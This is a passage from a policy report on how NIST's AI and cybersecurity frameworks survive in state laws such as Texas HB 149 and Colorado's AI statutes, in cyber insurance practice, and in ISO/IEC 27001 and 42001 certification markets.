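
HB 149 is good evidence that a document can gain legal standing after a president revokes the order behind it, even in a state whose leaders support that president. It is weaker evidence that the document will change what companies do, because companies have three other routes to the defence and can use another framework for the fourth.

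### Colorado's two laws

Colorado gave the AI RMF a larger role in a law that never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in important decisions about people. It required organisations using such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system's impact at least once a year and run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the "latest version" of the AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. The bill exempted some organisations with fewer than 50 employees from the programme requirement.

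The Act also included an affirmative defence, with stricter conditions than the later one in Texas. A company had to discover and cure a violation and comply with a framework, regardless of how it discovered the violation. If it relied on the AI RMF, it had to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 as well. The Act placed the burden of proof on the company. The defence applied only to actions by the attorney general, so a company could not have used it against a rejected job applicant suing under another anti-discrimination law.

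Colorado's law also relied on NIST for the meaning of some terms. It listed adversarial testing or red-teaming, "as those terms are defined or used by" NIST, as one way to discover a violation. Biden's order had asked NIST for red-teaming guidelines, so any definition in them could have become part of Colorado law.

Legislators first postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the original Act will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The AI company xAI and the Justice Department had challenged the Act in court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. The state's attorney general had also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. No court had decided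 whether the Act was lawful.

The lawsuits probably hastened the repeal, but they cannot fully explain it. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the Act in 2024, and the legislature had postponed it before the federal government went to court.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's challenge could delay its start. The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. Developers must tell the organisations using their tools about intended uses and known limitations. Those organisations must notify the people affected, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and offer a way to correct wrong data.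 They must also offer human review where commercially reasonable.

The new law does not mention NIST or require a risk management programme, and it has no defence for following a framework. A company still gets 60 days to cure most violations, but it is judged on whether it fixed the problem. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The law also voids contract clauses that make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their agreements with AI vendors at once.

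The AI RMF outlived a Colorado statute that had adopted it. The 2024 Act lasted almost exactly two years, and companies never had to comply with it, so a state statute is not always more durable than a federal order. A company that built a risk programme for Colorado gets no legal benefit from it there, but could use the same programme in Texas, where the AI RMF should count as another recognised framework.

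### Insurance regulators and other states

Insurance commissioners have brought the AI RMF into regulation without legislation, through a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, adopted the bulletin on 4 December 2023. The association cannot make law, so each state's regulator decides whether to issue the bulletin. By 2025 about half had done so.

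Regulators use the bulletin to remind insurers that laws on unfair trade practices still apply when they use AI to set prices or handle claims. They expect each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI. The insurer may base it on an outside framework, and the bulletin names version 1.0 of the AI RMF as the example. Doing so helps an insurer explain to an examiner how it controls its models, but gives it no defence in court. A new commissioner could withdraw the bulletin as easily as a president can revoke an order, but the insurance laws would remain, and insurers would still need to show that they complied with them.

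Montana enacted its Right to Compute Act in April 2025, three months after the revocation. The act mainly limits the state's power to restrict computing, but it also requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. The policy must consider the latest version of the AI RMF or a comparable standard. In the same year, Texas passed a separate law, SB 1964, which requires a state agency to write an AI code of ethics for public bodies in line with "AI RMF 1.0".

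In March 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill that resembled Colorado's Act and would have given companies credit for following the AI RMF. In both states the dispute was over the duties placed on companies, and the references to NIST were lost along with those duties. The AI references that have lasted are in laws that require less of private companies.

### When NIST rewrites a document that a state has named

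| Law or bulletin | NIST document | Version that counts | What following it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio data breach law, 2018 | Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171 or SP 800-53 | Current, with a year to adapt | Defence to tort claims |
| NAIC bulletin, 2023 | AI RMF | 1.0 | Support for an insurer's programme |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 (repealed) | AI RMF | Latest | Part of a duty and of a defence |
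| Montana Right to Compute Act, 2025 | AI RMF | Latest | Help in meeting a duty |
| Texas HB 149, 2025 | Generative AI Profile | Most recent | Defence for violations found by internal review |
| Texas SB 1964, 2025 | AI RMF | 1.0 | Basis for public bodies' code of ethics |

Four of the six laws use an open reference, so NIST can change what they reward or require without a vote in any state legislature. If NIST removed the profile's material on false information, as the White House's 2025 plan for the AI RMF might lead it to do, a Texas company could drop that part of its programme and still comply with the most recent version. If NIST added demanding new tests, the company would have to do more to keep its defence. Texas provides no grace period like Ohio's, though "substantially complies" allows some leeway. HB 149 also does not specify whether the relevant version is the one in force when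 the violation happened, when the company discovered it or when the case reaches court.

Tennessee tried to combine the two kinds of reference in its 2023 privacy law. It names version 1.0 of NIST's Privacy Framework, but a company that wants to keep its defence must adapt to later revisions within two years. If someone notices a revision, the delay gives the legislature time to object before the revision takes full effect.

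As a partial check on quality, Colorado's 2024 Act required a company using a framework that the Act did not name to show that the framework was at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own requirements. Under the Act's legal defence, however, this test did not apply to the AI RMF. Legislators had assumed that NIST's text would stay good enough. That assumption became risky for a law against discrimination once the White House had asked NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

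State constitutions may limit open references. Some state courts have held that a legislature cannot delegate lawmaking power to an outside body, and they may read a reference to a federal text as meaning the version that existed when the state law passed. An open reference is probably easier to defend in a safe harbour than in a duty, because nobody faces a penalty for ignoring the framework. Letting companies choose another recognised framework also makes the reference easier to defend, and it keeps the Texas defence available if NIST withdraws the profile.

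Laws that name a fixed version, such as SB 1964, avoid these problems but miss later improvements. Defence contracts that name Revision 2 have the same drawback.

### Federal preemption

The federal government can also try to override the state laws themselves. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. A president's order cannot preempt state law on its own.

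Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls this a clear rejection but argues that the pressure to centralise AI policy persists. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the White House has also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

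In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would mainly express the agency's opinion, and a court would have to decide whether a conflict existed. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

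These measures pose little danger to most of the laws that name NIST documents. Ohio's law concerns data breaches and gives companies a defence that lowers their legal risk, so an administration that objects to burdens on business is unlikely to target it. The order is a greater threat to laws that tie a framework to a legal duty, as Colorado's did.

A statute could do more, but Congress has not passed one. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would limit state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies the draft's rules for the most advanced models as the most important part for many companies. On 23 July Obernolte introduced much of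 that part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set national rules for transparency, audits and incident reporting, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, state purchasing rules, and rules for those who deploy or use AI. The defence in HB 149 and Montana's duty on infrastructure operators would therefore probably survive. The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois are at greater risk of preemption.

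Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the patchwork of state laws will continue, though a federal standard could follow.

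On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. It would be hard to decide whether a state law is more protective if it relies on the latest version of a NIST document, because its level of protection could change each time NIST revised the text.

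## What insurers ask for

Cyber insurers demand security measures, but studies of their application forms show that they rarely name a NIST framework. An insurer can reward a company for following one by charging it less or agreeing to cover it, which is why people often claim that insurers enforce government frameworks even when the government does not. Some insurers are excluding AI risk instead of telling customers how to manage it.

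### From the application form to the policy

Cyber insurance pays for losses from computer attacks and failures, including the cost of investigating a breach, restoring data and defending lawsuits. To apply, a company fills in a form about its business, data and security. The insurer's underwriter then assesses the answers and decides whether to cover the company and at what price.

Early cyber insurers relied on much more than the application form. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, 2006) describes insurers that also reviewed the applicant's hiring procedures, inspected its premises and scanned its network for weaknesses. These checks cost too much for a small policy. Adriko and Nurse (2024) point out in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* that insurers may now accept a small business on the form alone. For larger customers, they may add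 interviews, site visits or automated scans.

American insurers that sell in the regulated part of the market must file their forms and pricing rules with state regulators. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) collected 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California. They found 69 distinct pricing schedules, of which 39 took the applicant's security into account. Some of the other 30 charged every customer the same. In slides on the same research, Romanosky and colleagues showed how one insurer calculated a flat rate. The insurer assumed a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, an expected loss of $99.60. It then set the premium at $153, so that 35% of the price was left over.

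Where security does count, the insurer usually multiplies a base rate by a series of factors:

premium = base rate × coverage limit factor × security factor × claims history factor × …

One California insurer set one of these factors by asking whether the applicant had a written security policy and whether it reviewed the policy at least once a year. The factor was between 0.80 and 0.90 for an applicant that answered yes to both questions, and between 1.10 and 1.20 for one that answered no to both. If the rest of the formula came to $20,000, the first applicant would pay $16,000 to $18,000 and the second $22,000 to $24,000. The difference is at most $8,000 a year, which is enough to justify writing a security policy but would cover only a small part of the cost of meeting SP 800-171.

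Insurers create a stronger incentive when they refuse coverage. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, reports that the insurer Allianz turned down a financial company with inadequate protection for its network and devices, and an airport with weak backups and no multi-factor authentication (MFA) for remote access. MFA requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, such as a code sent to a phone.

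If the insurer accepts the applicant, the answers on the form can become part of the insurance contract. Some policies exclude losses caused by a failure to maintain the security measures described in the application. The form then works much like a contract clause that names a standard. If a company answered yes to a question about following the Cybersecurity Framework, its cover could depend on doing so.

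However, cyber policies usually last only a year, so if an insurer stopped asking for a standard, the requirement would be gone from most of its policies within a year.

### When the answers prove false

Cottage Health, a hospital group in California, found in 2013 that about 32,500 patient records had been accessible on the internet. It settled the patients' lawsuit for about $4.1 million. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, paid but sued in 2015 to recover the money. Columbia argued that Cottage had not maintained the measures described in its application, such as regularly checking for and installing security patches, and that some of its answers were false. A judge dismissed the case without deciding whether Columbia was right, because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first.

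Travelers took a more drastic approach with International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois whose chief executive had signed a statement that the company used MFA. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers investigated and concluded that MFA protected only the firewall, not the server the attackers had reached. In July it asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as though it had never existed. The company agreed within about two months, and so lost its cover for the attack and for anything later.

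Both insurers relied on specific security measures. After an attack, an investigator can check these far more easily than whether the policyholder conformed to a framework, so insurers have a practical reason to ask about individual measures rather than frameworks.

Disputes like the Travelers case also seem to be fairly unusual. The Geneva Association cites an analysis by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson of 4,650 cyber claims, in which 92% of reported losses were covered by the policy. A broker has an interest in showing that policies pay, and the figure does not measure how many customers were paid in full. The threat of losing cover probably influences companies more through the advice they get before signing than through lawsuits.

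### How often insurers name a framework

Three studies have examined large sets of application forms. They used different methods, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Study | Forms examined | NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Other standards and laws | Individual measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 24, from the US and UK, 2008–2016 | Not among the named standards they list | Payment card standard in 17; ISO 27001 in 7; UK Cyber Essentials in 1 | Malware protection in 23; backups in 19; encryption in 18 |
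| Romanosky and colleagues | 34, from filings in three US states, 2007–2017 | Named in none | An ISO standard in 1; payment card and privacy rules in almost all | Antivirus and encryption common; two-factor authentication less so |
| Adriko and Nurse | 68, from the US, UK and Australia, 2016–2023 | Compared with the questions; mentions not counted | Same method for ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials | Firewalls in 57; encryption in 55 |

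Woods and colleagues (2017) searched online for insurers' application forms and matched each question to two lists of recommended security measures. Insurers concentrated on a few measures and ignored others that security experts rank higher. None asked whether applicants kept an inventory of their devices and software, which comes first on one of the lists, published by the Center for Internet Security. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers favour measures that reduce the losses they would have to pay for and that work within a one-year policy.

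The older forms do not mention NIST's framework, partly because NIST published it only in 2014. Insurers told Romanosky and colleagues that they were starting to build it into their questionnaires. Adriko and Nurse had later forms, so they could test whether the questions covered the framework's content, even if the forms did not name it. They checked the questions against the five functions that the framework had at the time: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

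Almost every form (97%) covered some part of Protect, but 96% had nothing on Recover and about four-fifths had nothing on Respond. Insurers may skip these subjects because they often supply the lawyers and technicians who help a customer after an attack. Only one form covered every category in any function, but full coverage was never likely because the framework is broad and a form has to be short. The comparison between countries is more useful evidence. American forms matched NIST's framework slightly less well than the whole sample did, whereas British forms were generally closer to Cyber Essentials, a short list of technical measures backed by the British government. If American insurers were using their forms to enforce NIST's framework, the American forms should have matched it better.

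The standards that insurers did name were already enforced by somebody else. Card companies enforce the payment card standard through contracts and fines, and federal law requires hospitals and banks to follow privacy and security rules. A customer that breaks one of these rules may face a penalty or a lawsuit, and some cyber policies cover those costs. Insurers therefore had a direct financial reason to ask about them, whereas ignoring NIST's framework leads to no fine that an insurer might have to cover.

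A single measure can spread quickly without a framework, as MFA did. It was one of the less common topics in the filings up to 2017, but by 2022 Travelers was relying on a signed statement about it. Claims data from the insurer Coalition help explain why insurers care. In 45% of its ransomware claims in 2024, attackers got in through a virtual private network, which staff use to connect from outside, and in another 18% through remote desktop software. MFA makes both harder to enter with a stolen password.

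In TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about cyber risk insurance issues*, advisers and executives at security companies describe today's requirements as much stricter. They report that MFA is now non-negotiable and that underwriters want screenshots, logs or test results as proof. This fits the Allianz and Travelers examples, but these companies sell security products and advice, and the article cites no forms or court cases. Even their list of core requirements consists of individual measures and does not mention a NIST framework.

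### Whether insurance improves security

Surveys suggest that companies spend more on security to get insurance. The security company Sophos found that 76% of the firms it surveyed had invested more to apply for cover. Delinea, another security company, found that 96% of its respondents had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both companies benefit from the idea that insurance requires such products, and neither figure shows that the buyers suffered fewer attacks.

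A study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, summarised by the Geneva Association, provides better evidence. Ning used 2019 to 2022 data from a large American insurance broker, including security scores that outside firms produce by scanning a company's systems. These scores help predict attacks, but they had no meaningful effect on premiums and, unlike applicants' own questionnaire answers, did not significantly predict who got cover. Insurers also limited their risk by capping how much they would pay, particularly for large companies.

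Insurers seem to have relied on what applicants told them even when better information existed, though Ning cautions that only large insurers may have had access to the outside scores. The study also found no sign that companies became more careless after buying insurance, a common worry about any insurance.

The questions themselves are another weakness. Adriko and Nurse found that insurers often asked only whether a measure existed, not whether it worked. Some questions were also badly worded. A company that installs updates every two weeks might truthfully answer no when asked whether it installs them monthly. Insurance staff interviewed for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) also complained about rigid forms, and one wanted to know how effective an applicant's security measures were, given the risks it faced.

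Insurers also offer customers services such as security advice and warnings about new threats. The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh argues in a book on the industry that these services give insurers and their customers legitimacy but do little to improve data security. Many customers don't use them, and in one survey nearly a third did not know their policy included some of them for free. But some of the help is practical. In March 2024 insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software that criminals could use for ransomware attacks, and told them how to fix it.

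Insurers can probably get a company to adopt a particular measure by refusing to cover the company without it. There is much less evidence that insurers improve security as a whole, and almost none that they do so by making companies follow a government framework.

### AI exclusions and new AI policies

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. A cyber or professional liability policy might cover a loss caused by an AI system because nothing in the policy excluded such losses. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) was still silent in March 2026.

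Insurers now state explicitly how their policies treat AI, often by excluding it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a company that drafts standard policy wording and is unrelated to the ISO that sets international standards, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, which cover businesses when they injure people or damage property. An insurer that adds it will not pay under that policy for injury, property damage or harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, some insurers have gone further in policies that protect company directors and employers, with "absolute" exclusions for any claim arising from the use of AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American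 regulators for permission to exclude liabilities tied to businesses' use of AI.

Cyber policies have changed less, because insurers often treat an AI-assisted attack like any other attack. In December 2025 Coalition began covering harm to a company's reputation from deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). Other insurers have added cover for specific AI risks, sometimes with a sublimit, which caps one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit. Fenwick warns that such additions can narrow a customer's protection if they cover only the situations listed.

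There is little sign so far that insurers use any of these policies to enforce the AI RMF. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training business for insurance professionals, told the privacy association IAPP that insurers were considering whether applicants had basic AI policies, controlled access to data and trained their staff. But he could not confirm that AI governance was a standard criterion, and called the trend "directional rather than formalized at this stage" (Andrews, *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, 2026). Security executives quoted by TechTarget describe underwriters asking detailed questions about AI, but do not name a form or an insurer.

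No insurer is publicly known to require applicants to follow the AI RMF or hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Insurers are aware of the AI RMF, since the NAIC bulletin suggests it as a way to govern their own AI.

The clearest attempt to link insurance to an AI standard comes from a private company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and offers insurance alongside it. The standard draws on the AI RMF and other public frameworks but sets specific requirements that an auditor can test. Some of NIST's ideas could therefore reach AI companies through insurance under another name, much as most of the practices in OMB's 2024 memorandum survived in its replacement, but neither NIST nor the White House would control the wording.

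### Why insurers may be poor carriers of an AI standard

To offer a discount for following a standard, an insurer needs to know that companies following it have fewer or smaller losses. Cyber insurers had trouble with this for years. In the filings that Romanosky and colleagues studied, some admitted that they had based their prices on competitors' rates. One had too little cyber data, so it used ten years of claims from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others. AI insurers have even less data, and the technology changes faster. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so claims from two years ago may be of little use in predicting losses from the agents a company uses now.

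Losses may also arrive all at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will get around ten in a typical year and almost never more than twenty. Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects everyone. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion when the fault occurs. The real market is somewhere in between, but according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

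This weakens the case for requiring the AI RMF in particular. A customer that follows the framework carefully may catch problems in its own use of a model but can do little about a fault in the model itself. An insurer worried mainly about such faults would do better to limit its total exposure to each model than to check how every customer manages risk.

Insurers find it harder to impose demanding requirements when they are competing for customers, because one that asks fifty difficult questions about AI may lose business to one that asks five. Cyber insurance rates fell by 6% or 7% in each of the first three quarters of 2025, according to figures from the broker Marsh cited by TechTarget. Insurers can demand more when cover is scarce, but those demands may not last once it becomes plentiful again.

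Insurers can also exclude the risk. This costs far less than training underwriters to assess AI systems, and it leaves the insurer with little reason to care how the customer manages those systems. A company without this coverage has to pay for its own losses, which may make it more careful, but nobody outside the company then checks whether it follows a standard.

#### The case that insurers will drive standards

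The article on the OECD's site argues that insurers should require AI risk management as a condition of full cover, and suggests the AI RMF as one basis for it. It presents cyber insurance as proof that this works but offers no data. The studies of application forms give only partial support, because they show insurers asking for security measures rather than requiring a risk management framework.

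Trout and colleagues make a stronger argument. They accept that past claims are a poor guide to AI and propose that insurers price policies using tests of how a system performs, including red-teaming, instead of waiting years for loss data. Insurers could exclude failures of the underlying model, at least for now, and cover the risks a customer can control. They could also share data on incidents, as they did with malpractice claims against anaesthetists, which led to safer practices and lower premiums. There seems to be demand, since more than 90% of business leaders in an earlier Geneva Association survey wanted insurance designed for generative AI.

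The company behind AIUC-1 would profit if insurers followed this advice, and the report's co-authors may not all endorse every claim in it. The report also acknowledges that insurers face obstacles, because they need standards, data and trained staff at the same time, and each is less useful without the others.

Its main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Insurers came to use the laboratory's mark to decide whether to cover a product, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into law. The comparison has limits, because an electric lamp changes little after it passes a test, whereas a developer can update an AI agent every few weeks. Regular retesting could solve part of this problem, but it would cost money.

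The electrical example also supports private standards more than government ones. Insurers created those standards because they needed something they could check, and the law followed. The AI RMF does not provide testable requirements, so an insurer that wants them has more reason to choose something like AIUC-1 or to write its own questions.

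## Certification, customer contracts and the courts

Customers ask about standards more directly than insurers do. A hospital that wants to store patient records with a cloud company will usually send it a security questionnaire first, and may require a specific standard in the contract. Humphries (2024), in *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, reports that commercial contracts, and laws in many countries, cite ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Humphries leads the experts who maintain that standard and so is not a neutral judge of its success. Such contracts are nevertheless common, and the customers who write them seldom care who commissioned the standard.

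### Why companies keep a standard that no government requires

A supplier with 200 customers can pay an outside auditor once and send every customer the result, instead of answering 200 different questionnaires. In the United States the result is often a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls. Elsewhere it is more often an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

Companies then tend to arrange their records to suit the auditor. The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells the code of practice that accompanies ISO/IEC 27001. The 2005 edition, BSI's *Information technology. Security techniques. Code of practice for information security management*, suggests that companies cross-reference its clauses in their own guidelines so that auditors and business partners can check compliance more easily. After a few years, a company's policies, checklists and contracts may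 all follow one standard's numbering, and switching to another means redoing them.

Trained staff and compliance software also make it harder for a company to drop a standard. EY's *How can ISO certifications help you compete* (2026), a brochure from the accounting firm's certification business, offers courses for people who want to lead audits or implement a standard, as well as combined audits against several standards. Someone who has taken such a course has a good reason to recommend the same standard to their next employer. Compliance software often sorts a company's tasks under the headings of a particular framework, so employees see those headings every day even if none of them has read the original document.

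*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that auditing, procurement, insurance and investors' checks could govern AI alongside regulation. This approach is attractive because buyers enforce it by refusing suppliers who lack the right evidence. The paper does not claim that markets alone can protect society, since customers ask about risks to themselves. A bank buying a chatbot will want to know whether the supplier protects the bank's data, but has little commercial reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger design a pathogen.

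A supplier can also reassure customers without following a standard. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that some AI companies have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. A customer with such a promise needs less evidence of how the supplier manages risk.

### When one large buyer stops asking

In the 1980s the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that the existing users of a technical standard, known as its installed base, may stay with it even when all of them would be better off with a new one, because whoever moves first could end up alone. The political scientist Paul Pierson later applied similar reasoning to government, arguing that people spend money and learn skills on the assumption that an early choice will last, and that each investment makes that choice harder to reverse.

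A simple rule captures part of this. It is only illustrative, as are the numbers below. A company keeps a standard while

n·v + d ≥ c.

Here n is the number of parties that ask for the standard, v is the yearly value to the company of satisfying each one, d is the yearly benefit the company gets for itself, such as fewer security breaches, and c is the yearly cost of audits and staff time.

Suppose v is $5,000, d is $10,000 and c is $40,000. A company then needs at least six parties to ask for the standard, because 6 × $5,000 + $10,000 = $40,000. Now suppose the government buys from four companies, which also buy from one another, and it stops asking for the standard. Any company that drops the standard also stops asking its suppliers for it.

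| Company | Parties that ask at first | Left when the government stops | Left when other companies have stopped too | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, including the government | 5 | 5 | Drops the standard at once |
| B | 7, including the government and A | 6 | 5 | Drops it after A does |
| C | 8, including the government, A and B | 7 | 5 | Drops it after B does |
| D | 12, including the government, A, B and C | 11 | 8 | Keeps it, with benefits of $50,000 |

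The government's decision directly affects only company A, but B and C then drop the standard too. If B had one more independent customer asking for the standard, six parties would still be asking for it after A dropped out, so B would keep it, and so would C. A standard is therefore more likely to last when many unconnected customers ask for it than when most of the demand comes from one buyer and its suppliers.

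The rule leaves out the cost of starting. Suppose a company must spend $100,000 to adopt the standard and spreads this over five years. This adds $20,000 a year, bringing its yearly cost to $60,000, so adopting is worthwhile only if ten parties ask for the standard. If only seven ask, an existing user would keep the standard but a new company would not adopt it. Such a standard could seem widely used for years and still decline, as its users closed or merged and nobody replaced them.

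In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its software attestation form, a real case of a large buyer asking for less. SAFECode thought mature developers would meet NIST's framework anyway, and the large software companies among its members resemble company D. A small supplier that sells mainly to federal agencies is closer to company A.

### From a British code of practice to ISO/IEC 27001

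The strongest precedent for a standard that outgrew the government that commissioned it comes from Britain. According to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*, the Department of Trade and Industry and a group of leading companies formed a working party on information security in 1992. The British Standards Institution had published a code of practice by December 1993, when the MP Harry Cohen asked ministers whether they had put it into their contracts with technology suppliers.

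They mostly had not. In the DTI's answer, recorded in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 07 December 1993 vol 234 c146W*, 1993), the minister Patrick McLoughlin said that suppliers had to meet the government's own security requirements, and that adopting the code would be "evidence that security is taken seriously". The Home Office referred Cohen to the government's own security policy and methods of risk analysis (*HC Deb 03 December 1993 vol 233 c780W*, 1993). The code therefore had to attract users without a general government mandate.

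The code became a British Standard, BS 7799, on 15 February 1995. At first, companies could have an independent inspector check them against it but could not get a formal certificate. c:cure, a certification scheme supported by the DTI, started in April 1997. BSI also wrote a second part of the standard, which sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation handles security. An auditor can certify a company against those requirements more easily than against general advice.

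The DTI withdrew its support for c:cure in October 2000, once auditors had accreditation rules that were accepted across Europe. Certification continued under those rules. The first part of BS 7799 became an international standard, ISO/IEC 17799, in the same year, as Out-Law News reported. The second part became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. Gordon Brown abolished the DTI when he became prime minister in June 2007 and divided its work between two new departments. Later governments reorganised those departments several times.

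ISO (2017), the international standards body, counted 33,290 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2016. GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) reports 96,709 at the end of 2024, covering 179,877 sites. The number had nearly tripled in eight years, although the two counts may not be fully comparable. Comparing 2024 with 2023 would be less reliable, because Chinese certificates were missing from the 2023 survey, as Kline explains in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*. Humphries gives a much larger figure, over 500,000 organisations, but that is the total over 25 years and includes organisations that no longer hold a certificate.

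The text has changed a great deal. BSI withdrew the 1995 edition of the code in May 1999 (BSI, *Information security management*, 1995) and the British edition of ISO/IEC 17799 in June 2005. ISO/IEC 27001 is in its third edition. A contract that still named BS 7799 would refer to a document BSI stopped maintaining long ago.

The standard's change of owner was probably its strongest protection. Once BSI had handed the text to an international committee, no British minister could rewrite or withdraw it. NIST has not handed over its frameworks in this way. But British ministers never tried to get rid of the standard. When ISO/IEC 27001 was launched, the industry minister, Alun Michael, called it a "milestone". The British case is therefore good evidence that a standard can last without its sponsor, but little evidence of whether it could survive a hostile one.

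### ISO/IEC 42001 and the mappings between AI standards

ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Their joint committee on AI developed it, so it did not depend on Biden's executive order. According to CEPA, a Washington research institute, companies that want a certificate must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Dhiman. A certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit each year.

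ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as the security standard ISO/IEC 27001. A company already certified to the older standard can reuse many of its procedures and often its auditor, so adopting the new one costs it less. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that it had gained certification for four AI services, and it passed its first yearly audit in November 2025 with no findings.

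Few others had followed by early 2026. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, estimated that fewer than 500 organisations worldwide held the certificate. The company had a reason to prefer a low number, because it used the estimate to persuade customers that they could still be early. If the estimate is roughly right, there were nearly 200 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for each organisation certified to the AI standard. This gap does not necessarily mean the AI standard has failed, because ISO/IEC 42001 was only two years old and the system for checking its auditors was newer still. ISO and the IEC published requirements for those auditors in 2025, and Britain's accreditation service approved BSI to issue certificates in January 2026. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) is the latest edition of the yearly survey of ISO certificates and the first to cover the AI standard, which should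 make the standard's growth easier to follow.

The certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, not whether a particular model is safe. Dhiman points out that the standard leaves contracts, laws and circumstances to define which risks are unacceptable. A developer could follow its procedures faithfully and still release a model that outsiders consider dangerous.

The AI RMF has no certificate, but companies can connect it to ISO/IEC 42001 through a crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of one standard with those of another. NIST has published several between the AI RMF and international standards. Dhiman, for example, matches the ISO standard's clauses on leadership and context with the Govern function. A company can use such a table to answer a customer's questions about the AI RMF with records it already keeps for its ISO auditor.

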